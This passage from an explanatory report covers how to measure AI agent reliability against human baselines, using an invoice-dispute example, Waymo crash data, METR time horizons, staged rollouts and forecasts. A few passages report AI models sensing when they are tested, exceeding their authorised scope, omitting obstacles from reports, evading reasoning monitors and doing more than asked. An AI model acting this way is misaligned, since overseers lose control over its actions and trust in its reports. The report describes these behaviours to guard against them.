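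Suppose the company tests 500 disputes. Only the clerk is right in nine of them, and only the agent is right in seven. The agent's accuracy is therefore lower by 2/500, or 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The upper bound on the difference is 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.8, or about 1.7 points, which is below the two-point margin, so the agent passes.

If the counts were 12 and six, the agent would be behind by 1.2 points, with an upper bound of about 2.6, and would fail. McNemar's test on the same counts gives 2.0, below the 3.84 needed for significance. A company that looked only for a significant difference would find none and might wrongly treat the agent as equal to its clerks.

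The company should keep comparing new agents with the original human standard, even after one agent has passed. If each new agent only has to come within two points of the last one, the success rate could fall from 97% to 95% and then to 93% without any agent failing the comparison.

### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

Comparisons with human performance are most developed for driverless cars. Waymo, which runs taxis without drivers in several US cities, records every mile its cars drive, and US regulators require it to report crashes. Estimating how often people would have crashed on the same roads is harder.

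*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, compares Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, overall and in 11 types of crash. The human rate is based on police records of crashes in the areas where Waymo operates, limited to the types of vehicle and road that match Waymo's driving. The study counts crashed vehicles per mile because a collision between two human drivers should count for both.

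Up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates than human drivers of crashes involving any reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions. Waymo had 96% fewer of these collisions with a reported injury (confidence interval 87% to 99%). No type of crash was significantly more common for Waymo.

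Human crash rates need to be corrected because people don't report every crash. US regulators estimate that police records miss about 32% of injury crashes, so researchers raise the human rate by nearly half. Critics can reasonably question an adjustment that large, but it has little effect on the largest differences. Without it, a 96% reduction would still be about 94%.

A stronger criticism is that the human rate includes drunk and exhausted people in old cars, while Waymo's cars are new and well maintained. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a taxi with a sober professional driver needs a different comparison. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, partly answer this criticism using insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models with modern safety equipment.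 Insurance claims don't depend on police reports, but the comparison still doesn't isolate careful drivers.

Waymo's employees wrote the crash study, but the crash reports and mileage are public, so others can check the calculations. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless-car safety, has long warned against drawing conclusions about deaths from so few miles. Human drivers would on average cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles, so the data can't show whether Waymo prevents deaths as effectively as injuries.

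The invoice company likewise needs to compare the agent with its clerks on the same type of dispute. The agent was right on 98% of price disputes, while the clerks are right on 97% of all disputes. Suppose the clerks' average combines 99% on price disputes with 94% on the others. The agent is then worse than the clerks at the disputes it would take over. Giving it the 120 price disputes a week would raise the total number of errors from six to about seven, whereas comparing it with the clerks' overall average suggested a fall to about five. The change would still make financial sense, since it saves $2,640 a week and the extra errors cost about $1,320, but it wouldn't improve quality.

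### Is human level the right bar?

"Human level" depends on which people the agent is compared with. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a stricter standard than the average driver. In an office, an agent's effect on errors depends on whom it replaces. If two clerks are right 99% of the time, two others are right 95% of the time, and each pair handles half of 200 disputes a week, an agent that is right 97% of the time only matches the average. Errors would fall from six a week to four if it replaced the weaker pair, but rise to eight if it replaced the stronger pair.

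The break-even formula already allows for agents making more damaging errors than people, so setting a stricter bar for that reason would count the damage twice. Agents can do more damage at the same success rate because they fail in ways that colleagues find hard to anticipate. A human researcher who got no answer from 22% of an experiment's runs would probably suspect the setup before announcing a discovery. People also ask for help when they are lost, while the agents on Princeton's tracker are poor at signalling which of their answers are wrong.

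Agents also differ from human clerks in accountability, which is harder to quantify. A clerk can explain a decision, learn from a complaint and lose their job over repeated carelessness. An agent can't be held responsible in that way, so the company remains responsible for what it does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A supplier who receives a wrong decision needs a person with the authority to correct it. That is a good reason to require an appeal process, but it isn't clear why the agent should also need a success rate of 99.5%.

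Demanding much more than human performance has a drawback, because the worse human work continues in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) uses a model to compare introducing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of its scenarios, the earlier introduction saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. However, a terrible early crash could turn the public against the technology and delay it, which would weaken the case for moving early.

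The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to invoices. If an agent is right 98% of the time and its errors cost no more than a clerk's, a company that waits for 99.5% will have two avoidable errors a week. Those errors and the lost savings cost $6,600 a week. Some of the errors also affect suppliers, so waiting doesn't necessarily protect them.

The argument for waiting is much stronger when the company doesn't know how bad the agent's worst errors can be. The company can judge clerks by their record over many years, but a new agent has no such record. Until it has one, matching the clerks' success rate is a better reason to hand over small, reversible decisions than to hand over large payments.

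## Checking whether test results hold in real work

An agent can pass a sound test and still do worse in real work. Suppose the invoice agent gets 580 of 601 test disputes right, which is enough to show a 95% success rate. If real disputes arrive with missing attachments, or the automatic check overlooked something that matters to suppliers, its success rate in real work could be well below 95%. Most of the evidence on this gap comes from software and AI companies, which already give agents a lot of work. Other companies can check for the gap themselves by introducing an agent in stages.

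### How a test differs from the job

Test designers write complete instructions so that a task is fair to anyone who attempts it. METR notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the project. For example, an agent that sees only the first invoice for an order may conclude that the supplier forgot half the goods, while a clerk may remember that this supplier always bills in two parts. Lee adds that tasks at work often depend on other tasks, their goals can change partway through, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

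An automatic check covers only what its designer thought of. In an invoice dispute, software can check whether the agent used the right amount and bank account, but it can't easily tell whether the agent's letter also promises the supplier a discount next year.

Mistakes in a test also rarely have lasting effects, as Witkin stresses. An agent may do well in a test by retrying after an error message, but in real work, retrying a payment could pay the supplier twice.

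Some models can also tell when they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for two models of November 2026. A model might notice invented names, tidy folders or an unusually precise request. If it then takes more care than it would at work, the test result is too high. The company can reduce this risk by testing the agent on real disputes, with the original emails and typing errors left in.

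### Code that passes its tests but fails review

In its *Research Update* (2025), METR measured the effect of automatic scoring on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. It first ran the projects' tests on code written by an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model. It then picked one run per task at random, and a person judged whether the project could accept the code without substantial extra work. The reviewer looked for five kinds of problem, including missing core functions, too few tests, poor documentation and formatting that broke the project's rules.

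The agent's code passed the automatic tests about 38% of the time, but METR judged none of it ready to use. Much of the code worked but still needed tidying before anyone could add it to the project. The sample was only 18 tasks, so the agent's true rate of producing ready-to-use code could be as high as 15%.

METR (2026) later ran a larger study with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems that uses software tests to check solutions. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's official code, reviewed 296 solutions by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. According to The Decoder, they work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. LeadDev, a site for software managers, reports that the share ranged from half to two thirds, depending on the model.

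Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent with people's code too, so METR mixed in human-written solutions already known to be good. If maintainers accepted 80% of those and 40% of the agents' solutions that passed the tests, the agents' adjusted acceptance rate would be 40% divided by 80%, or 50%. METR's finding of roughly half also accounts for this strictness and inconsistency.

The test scores and the maintainers' verdicts differed by 24 percentage points, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting code included poor quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of the main function. Their verdicts may also have improved more slowly than the test scores, though the evidence for that is weaker.

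METR doesn't present this as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents had no chance to receive comments and revise their code, as a human programmer normally would. Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns in an article on coding benchmarks that tests from open-source projects can have this problem because programmers wrote them to check one particular solution.

The invoice company should have a senior clerk read a sample of both the passes and the failures. It can't assume that half of its passes are bad, because that share depends on how much the automatic check covers. Suppose the check passes 95% of the agent's results, and the clerk rejects four of 40 passes. The agent's success rate is then about 86% (0.95 × 0.9), ignoring any failures that the clerk would have accepted. With a sample of only 40, the rate could be from about 72% to 92%, all of which is below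 the required 95%.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers give coding agents work throughout the day. The company has used records of these tasks, none of which were designed as a test, to estimate how often the agents succeed.

For its September 2026 report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the sessions from January to July. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed, so the lengths are less certain than METR's, which mostly come from timing people. OpenAI also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which could distort the success rate. For example, if there were 46 successes, 54 failures and 25 unclear outcomes, the published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

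The September report counted a task as a success even if a person had stepped in to help, which happened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's November update instead gave the share of tasks that agents completed without help. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

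The rate varied widely by type of work. Two of the figures in this table come from a Russian news report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46%…* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI's own summary.

| Task | Success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Starting a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
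| Writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs finished models for users) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of the differences may come from task length, since answering a question usually takes less time than building new infrastructure. But a company that read only the 46% average could badly misjudge how an agent would do on the tasks at either end of the table.

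Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial…* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegated. Researchers may have raised the success rate by learning which tasks agents handle well and no longer giving them the others, but they may also have lowered it by trusting newer models with harder work.

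The same could happen with invoices. If clerks learn to give the agent mostly price disputes, which it handles best, its success rate rises without any change in the agent. To remove this effect, the company can calculate the success rate for each kind of dispute and average the rates using the same weights every month:

adjusted success rate = w_1 × s_1 + w_2 × s_2 + …

Here s_1 is the agent's success rate on the first kind of dispute and w_1 is that kind's usual share of the work, such as 60% for price disputes. The adjustment works only if the agent gets a fair sample of each kind. If clerks keep the hardest price disputes for themselves, even the adjusted rate will be too high.

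### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses company records to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task agents can handle at work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The Google estimate is based on a chart covering a single period, which the company published when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

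His benchmark estimates start from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with each rise of about five points in the index, so a model's score gives a rough horizon even if METR hasn't tested that model. The resulting estimates are about nine hours, which is 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI, and about six hours, which is 41 times as long as the one at Google.

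Naam also finds that the gap is widening. From June to October, the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted, and more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of rapid AI progress published in 2025.

OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough check. The last two rows of this table come from fitting METR's formula to the two success rates above them, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups.

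| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only somewhat slower than the 3.6 months reported for benchmark tasks. The 80% horizon grew much more slowly, at a rate that would double it in about 19 months. The agents improved a lot, but their odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length and slowed the growth of the 80% horizon.

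The 80% figures are far below the shortest tasks used to calculate them, so small changes in the measured success rates can change them a lot. The 80% horizon would be 24 minutes if the October rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, and only ten minutes if it were 37%, because the curve would be even flatter. Naam had more data than these four numbers, since OpenAI also published rates for other task lengths. Even so, a change of a few minutes in an 80% horizon over a few months is weak evidence of a trend.

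### How much of the gap is real

Some failures may not be the agents' fault, because researchers sometimes give them ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools sometimes break. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. The rough calculation gives him some support. If 10% of the tasks were impossible and the published rates included them, the 80% horizon for October would be 26 minutes instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, it would be 44 minutes, still only a twelfth of nine hours.

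This correction makes sense only for problems that a company can fix before it uses the agent, such as a broken connection to the order database. If suppliers write ambiguous emails, the agent has to handle them, and its failures on them matter as much as any others.

Differences in the human times could explain more of the gap. METR's testers had never seen the projects before, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might do the same work up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe staff who know the code well, a 16-minute task at OpenAI could correspond to one of up to 160 minutes in METR's suite. That would shrink the gap from a factor of 33 to about three. Naam is right that a factor of ten doesn't explain the whole gap, but it would explain most of it. This correction doesn't apply if the estimates describe a newcomer.

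Some of the difference from METR's results may also come from OpenAI's rougher measure of task length, because random errors in the human times shorten the 80% horizon. The nine-hour figure in the comparison is an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon on the version of METR's chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

After 11 weeks reviewing research inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, Infobae reports. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that AI may soon drive its own development. Naam, whose view METR's findings seem at first to contradict, points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending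 and other inputs appear to explain much of the faster pace.

Both findings can be right. A researcher who checks everything can get great value from an agent that fails half the time. In an OpenAI survey described by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's latest internal model to a mid-career engineer who had only a 2024 model to help, but that doesn't mean they would let the agent work alone. The invoice company needs to know how often the agent is right without help, and Naam's evidence is a good reason not to estimate that from a benchmark, even if the gap is closer to three than to 33.

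### Setting aside the company's own cases

The first check after the general benchmarks uses a held-out set, a group of the company's own disputes that nobody uses while developing the agent. The company might adjust the agent's instructions using disputes from January to June, then test it once on disputes from July. If the developers rewrite the instructions to fix mistakes the agent made on the July disputes, the company needs new disputes for the next test.

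Researchers at Princeton and the UK's AI Security Institute applied the same principle to much harder work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how they gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Because the answers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned them in training or found them online. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote and rejected both attempts.

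The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the records of the two runs. The agents had ignored explicit limits on the length of the paper, dropped promising ideas after trying them on poor data, and stopped after spending less than half of their budget for model calls. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. But the team learned from the records why the agents failed, which it could not have learned from a score alone. The invoice company should also read the records of failed disputes.

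### Shadow runs on live disputes

In a shadow run, the agent works on live cases but its output has no effect. Each new dispute goes to a clerk as usual, and the agent gets a copy at the same time. It can read the company's records but not change them, and software stores the letters and payments the agent would have sent.

The clerk must decide before seeing the agent's answer, which might influence the decision. The agent must not have access to the clerk's notes, because it could copy the result from them.

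This stage is cheap because the clerks are doing the work anyway. Running the agent on 200 disputes a week costs $600. If the clerks are right 97% of the time, the agent is right 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 15 disputes a week. A senior clerk can settle those for about $385, and should also check a sample of the disputes where the agent and the clerks agree.

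The time needed depends on how many disputes the agent handles:

| Stage | Disputes a week | 59 cases (shows 95% if there are no errors) | 299 cases (shows 99% if there are no errors) | 601 cases (shows 95% with up to 21 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run on every dispute | 200 | 2 working days | 1.5 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Live use on a quarter of disputes | 50 | 1.2 weeks | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
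| Live use on a tenth of disputes | 20 | 3 weeks | 15 weeks | 30 weeks |

An agent as good as the clerks would probably fail the 59-case test, so the company would do better to run the agent in shadow for three weeks rather than two days. If suppliers send different kinds of dispute at the end of the month, the company might also keep the test running through a month-end.

These times don't include the wait for hidden errors to appear. An underpaid supplier may complain within days, but an overpaid one may say nothing until an audit. If complaints usually take four weeks to arrive, the company won't have a complete count of errors from a three-week test until week seven, unless a senior clerk checks the results sooner.

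A shadow run also can't show how suppliers would react. If the agent tries to ask a supplier for a missing delivery note, the supplier never receives the question and the run stops there. If this happens in 30 of the week's 200 disputes, the company has tested the agent on only 170, and the other 30 are probably harder than average. The company should report those 30 separately and not count them as successes.

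### Release to a small share of cases

The next stage is to let the agent handle a tenth of the disputes, or 20 a week, with a person reading every draft before it goes out. Software should pick these disputes at random. If clerks choose them, the company, like OpenAI, will struggle to tell whether the agent improved or the work got easier.

Giving the agent a tenth of the disputes and reviewing its drafts limits errors while the company learns how well it performs. If the agent is right on only 90% of live disputes, it would make 20 errors a week handling all of them without review. On a tenth of the disputes, it would make two, and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would let one through every two or three weeks. The company should record whether each draft was correct before review. Otherwise, it will measure the combined success rate of the agent and the reviewer, and may wrongly decide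 that it can do without the reviewer.

The live stage is meant to find problems that the shadow run couldn't reveal, so it doesn't have to repeat the whole proof of 95% reliability, which would take 30 weeks for 601 cases. If contact with real suppliers causes a new kind of failure in 5% of disputes, the company has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in three weeks, or 60 disputes. For a problem that affects 1% of disputes, the chance is only about 45%, so the company would probably miss it.

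If the three weeks go well, the company can give the agent a quarter of the disputes, then half, then all of them. It should reduce review separately, because if it makes both changes in the same week, it won't know which one caused any new errors.

### Limits and stopping rules

The company also has to decide what the agent may do at each stage. It might let the agent only write drafts at first, then send letters, and later make payments up to $500, with ordinary software enforcing each limit. The agent should never be able to change a supplier's bank details, whatever its success rate.

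When software blocks a forbidden action, the company should still record the attempt as a failure. An agent that tries to pay $5,000 when its limit is $500 has done no damage, but it may later do something that nobody thought to block.

The company should write its stopping rules before the live stage begins, when nobody yet has an interest in explaining away the results. One rule might be to stop the agent if four or more of its 20 drafts in a week are wrong:

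| True success rate | Chance of stopping in a given week | Average wait until the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.6% | 63 weeks |
| 90% | 13% | 7.5 weeks |
| 80% | 59% | 1.7 weeks |

The rule catches a bad agent quickly and rarely stops a good one, but it is slow to catch an agent that falls slightly short. To catch that kind of agent, the company needs the running total over many weeks. Severe errors need a stricter rule. A single payment to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier should stop the agent at once, even if its other results are excellent.

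A stopping rule is useful only if someone can take over the work. At full use, stopping the agent would return 200 disputes a week to the clerks, or about 100 hours of work. A company that had let its clerks go would be under strong pressure to keep using an agent it knew was failing.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In *AI #188*, Mowshowitz attributes the decision to "alignment failures", meaning that the model did not behave as its developers intended. OpenAI instead released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it described as close to Astra in quality.

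A high average success rate would not have answered this concern, because an agent can complete more tasks than its predecessor and also exceed its permissions more often. OpenAI in effect treated staying within scope as a separate condition for release, like the safety floors that Hsu and colleagues propose for banks.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, at less than a third of the cost. According to the safety report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading software that monitors a model's written reasoning. These comparisons are with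 GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how far OpenAI had fixed the problem that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what users want and tends to do more than they asked. Early users complained about these problems, which the model's higher scores did not reveal. Most of the reactions he gathered were negative, but people with complaints are more likely to post, so the reactions don't measure how often the model fails. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do on making the models pleasant to work with.

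For the invoice company, the most worrying of these findings is that agents can leave obstacles out of their reports. If the agent can't open a delivery record, settles the dispute anyway and doesn't mention the problem, a reviewer who reads only the final letter is unlikely to notice. The company can have software compare each report with the log of the agent's actions and send the dispute to a clerk whenever the agent failed to open a required document.

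### When to test again

An agent needs a new test when its model or scaffold changes, because the scaffold can matter as much as the model. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in coding agents between April and December 2025 came from scaffolds such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, not from better models. It bases this on what software engineers noticed at the time. If this is right, a company that rejected an agent in April could have got a different result in December with the same model and a newer scaffold. A change of scaffold could also break an agent that used to work.

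The company can test a new version without interrupting the old one. It first runs the new version on the 601 stored disputes, which costs about $1,800 because the company already knows the right answers. If the new version does clearly worse than the old one, the company can reject it the same day. Otherwise the company does a shadow run on live disputes, since months of adjusting the agent may have made it unusually good at the stored ones.

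If the provider withdraws the old model before the new test is complete, the company has to return the work to its clerks or have someone review every draft. Reviewing the drafts for 200 disputes costs $1,000 a week, or $3,000 over a three-week test. It is worth asking the provider how much notice it gives before withdrawing a model.

The agent's success rate can also fall because the work changes, even if the agent doesn't. If price disputes drop from 60% to 40% of all disputes, the invoice agent's success rate falls from 90% to 86%. The company can spot a change in the mix by counting each kind of dispute every week, without grading any of them. While price disputes make up 60% of the work, their weekly number will vary by chance but stay between about 106 and 134 in 95% of weeks. If it is below 106 for several weeks in a row, the company has reason to recalculate the success rate for the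 new mix. If the other disputes include a kind that the agent hasn't seen before, the company also has reason to run a fresh test.

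## Estimating when an agent will be reliable enough

If the invoice agent fails the company's test, the managers can estimate how long they would have to wait for one that passes. There are two ways to estimate this wait, or time-to-reliability. The horizon method takes an agent's time horizon and assumes that it keeps growing at its usual rate. The log-odds method extends the trend in the success rate on a fixed set of cases. Both assume that past progress continues, but their estimates for the same task can differ by more than a year.

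### The horizon method

Let R be the required success rate and h_R the length of task that the best agent completes at that rate today. L is the length of the task the company wants to hand over, and D is the doubling time, meaning how long the horizon takes to double. The wait is:

time-to-reliability = D × log2(g × L / h_R)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. The factor g corrects for real work being harder than the test. If g is 10, a half-hour dispute is as hard for the agent as a five-hour test task. A negative result means the agent is already good enough.

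In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest published horizon, and the logistic curve through its two METR horizons gives a 95% horizon of 5.1 minutes. A 30-minute dispute is almost six times as long, so the horizon has to double 2.55 times, or 5.88 times if g is 10. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 196.5 days for the whole series since 2019. The table also includes a doubling time of four months, which is close to several later estimates.

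| Doubling time | Wait if g = 1 | Date | Wait if g = 10 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 227 days | September 2026 | 523 days | July 2027 |
| 4 months | 10 months | December 2026 | 23.5 months | January 2028 |
| 196.5 days | 502 days | June 2027 | 1,155 days | April 2029 |

### What had happened by November 2026

The earliest date has passed, but nobody has published a 95% horizon that would show whether the forecast came true.

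On METR's own tasks, an agent may have reached 95% even sooner. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, has an 80% horizon of four hours and a 50% horizon of at least 16. A logistic curve through 4 and 16 hours gives a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes, comfortably longer than a dispute takes. But 16 hours is a minimum, and if the true 50% horizon is more than about 25 hours, the curve is flatter and the 95% horizon is less than half an hour.

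September 2026 was clearly too early, however, for real research work at OpenAI. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on the company's own research tasks is 16 minutes, so agents there would succeed on fewer than 80% of half-hour tasks.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from a wait of 10 months (a four-month doubling time and g = 1) and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Wait |
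|---|---|---|
| Required success rate | 90% to 99% | 3 to 26 months |
| Difficulty of real work, g | 1 to 33 | 10 to 30 months |
| Doubling time | 89 to 196.5 days | 7 to 16 months |
| 95% horizon today | 15 to 3.4 minutes | 4 to 13 months |
| Length of the task | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 6 to 14 months |

The required success rate has the largest effect, but the company chooses it. Of the inputs the company has to estimate, g matters most because its plausible values vary so much. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with OpenAI's records gives a g of 33, although much of that gap may come from comparing newcomers' times with experts'. Outside software, g could be far higher. A talk or note by METR from January 2026 puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

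A large g also makes the date more sensitive to errors in the doubling time, D. An error of one month in D moves the date by about two and a half months if 2.55 doublings remain, and by almost six months if 5.88 remain.

The company can avoid guessing g by measuring the horizon on its own cases. In the invented test of 100 disputes, the 95% horizon was about 18 minutes. It then needs to grow by only 0.73 of a doubling, which would take about three months if D is four months. But the test was small and left a range of 82% to 96% for the success rate on half-hour disputes, so the wait could be anywhere from zero to seven months.

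Reviewing the agent's work can shorten the wait more than faster progress would. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors lowers the required success rate from 95% to 81%. With g = 10 and a four-month doubling time, the wait falls from 23.5 to 9 months.

The method is useless for tasks whose length doesn't predict success. METR mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming job and a model's success rate, though expensive jobs should generally take longer.

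### Published doubling times

METR's January 2026 figures differ mainly because they cover different periods. The horizon had doubled every 196.5 days on average since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Starting later captures recent progress better but leaves fewer models to fit a line to, and the newest models have the least certain horizons. Opus 4.6 made progress look much faster, but Lee warned in April 2026 that the acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

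Other estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. The UK government's AI Security Institute put it at 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, gave 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Faisal reported about 3.6 months when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on longer tasks in November.

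The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough check on how fast the 80% horizon doubles, using Naam's rule that each doubling corresponds to about five points. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46%…*, Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At these rates, the horizon would double every 4.3 and 3.7 months, respectively. The check isn't fully independent, because the five-point rule comes from models that METR had tested.

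Choices of method affect these estimates less than they affect the horizons themselves. The mistake METR corrected in March 2026 had lengthened recent 50% horizons by up to a quarter. Correcting it removes about a third of a doubling from two years of growth, which would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to roughly 93.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date in the invoice calculation by about five months.

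ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. The analysis is a blog post with code written almost entirely by AI, so it needs independent checking.

### The log-odds method

A company can also run each new agent on the same cases and follow the success rate. A straight line through the percentages would eventually pass 100%, so it is better to use the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. The log-odds are 0 at 50%, 2.94 at 95% and 4.60 at 99%. Suppose the success rate rises from p_1 to p_2 in m months. If the log-odds keep rising at the same pace, the remaining wait is:

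m × [logodds(R) − logodds(p_2)] / [logodds(p_2) − logodds(p_1)]

OpenAI's own research tasks provide an example, with success rates for March and October 2026.

| Human time for the task | March | October | Wait from October for 95% | Wait from October for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 21 months | 32 months |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 19 months | 28 months |

For the shorter tasks, this means 95% in mid-2028 and 99% in mid-2029. But the longer tasks would reach those rates first, which is hard to believe. This happens because their log-odds rose faster over these seven months, and the method extends that difference for years. The forecast is also sensitive to small errors. If the October rate for the shorter tasks were 43% instead of 46%, the wait for 95% would be 24 months, and if it were 49%, the wait would be 18 months.

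The calculation assumes that the tasks and scoring stay the same, that the log-odds of success rise at a constant rate, and that nothing stops the success rate from approaching 100%. Two measurements aren't enough to tell whether the log-odds are rising at a constant rate.

Suppose the invoice company tests an agent on its 601 stored disputes in February 2026, and the agent gets 505 right, or 84%. In October, a newer agent gets 547 right, or 91%. At that pace, an agent will reach 95% after another eight months. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% range for that wait, from chance variation alone, is three to 23 months. Using the same disputes both times should narrow the range somewhat. A third and a fourth test, as new models come out, would help more.

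The two methods agree if the slope of the agent's success curve stays the same. Each doubling of the horizon adds β, the slope in METR's formula, to the log-odds at every task length. With the company's β of 0.81 and a four-month doubling time, the log-odds should rise by 0.20 a month. They rose by 0.08 a month, which is equivalent to the horizon on invoice disputes doubling every ten months. The difference could be due to chance, or progress may be slower on invoices than on software.

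### Whether 95% follows 50%

In METR's first estimates in 2025, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. Results for individual models are much less regular. The first two rows of this table come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion, and the third comes from The Decoder.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
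| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 4 hours | At least 4 |

METR enlarged its task suite between the third and fourth rows, so the values before and after aren't strictly comparable. Still, the 50% horizon more than doubled from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 while the 80% horizon hardly changed, and the 80% horizon then more than tripled with Mythos Preview. The two horizons have grown by broadly similar amounts over several models, but either can stay flat for a few months, so a company that needs an agent next quarter can't rely on the average growth rate.

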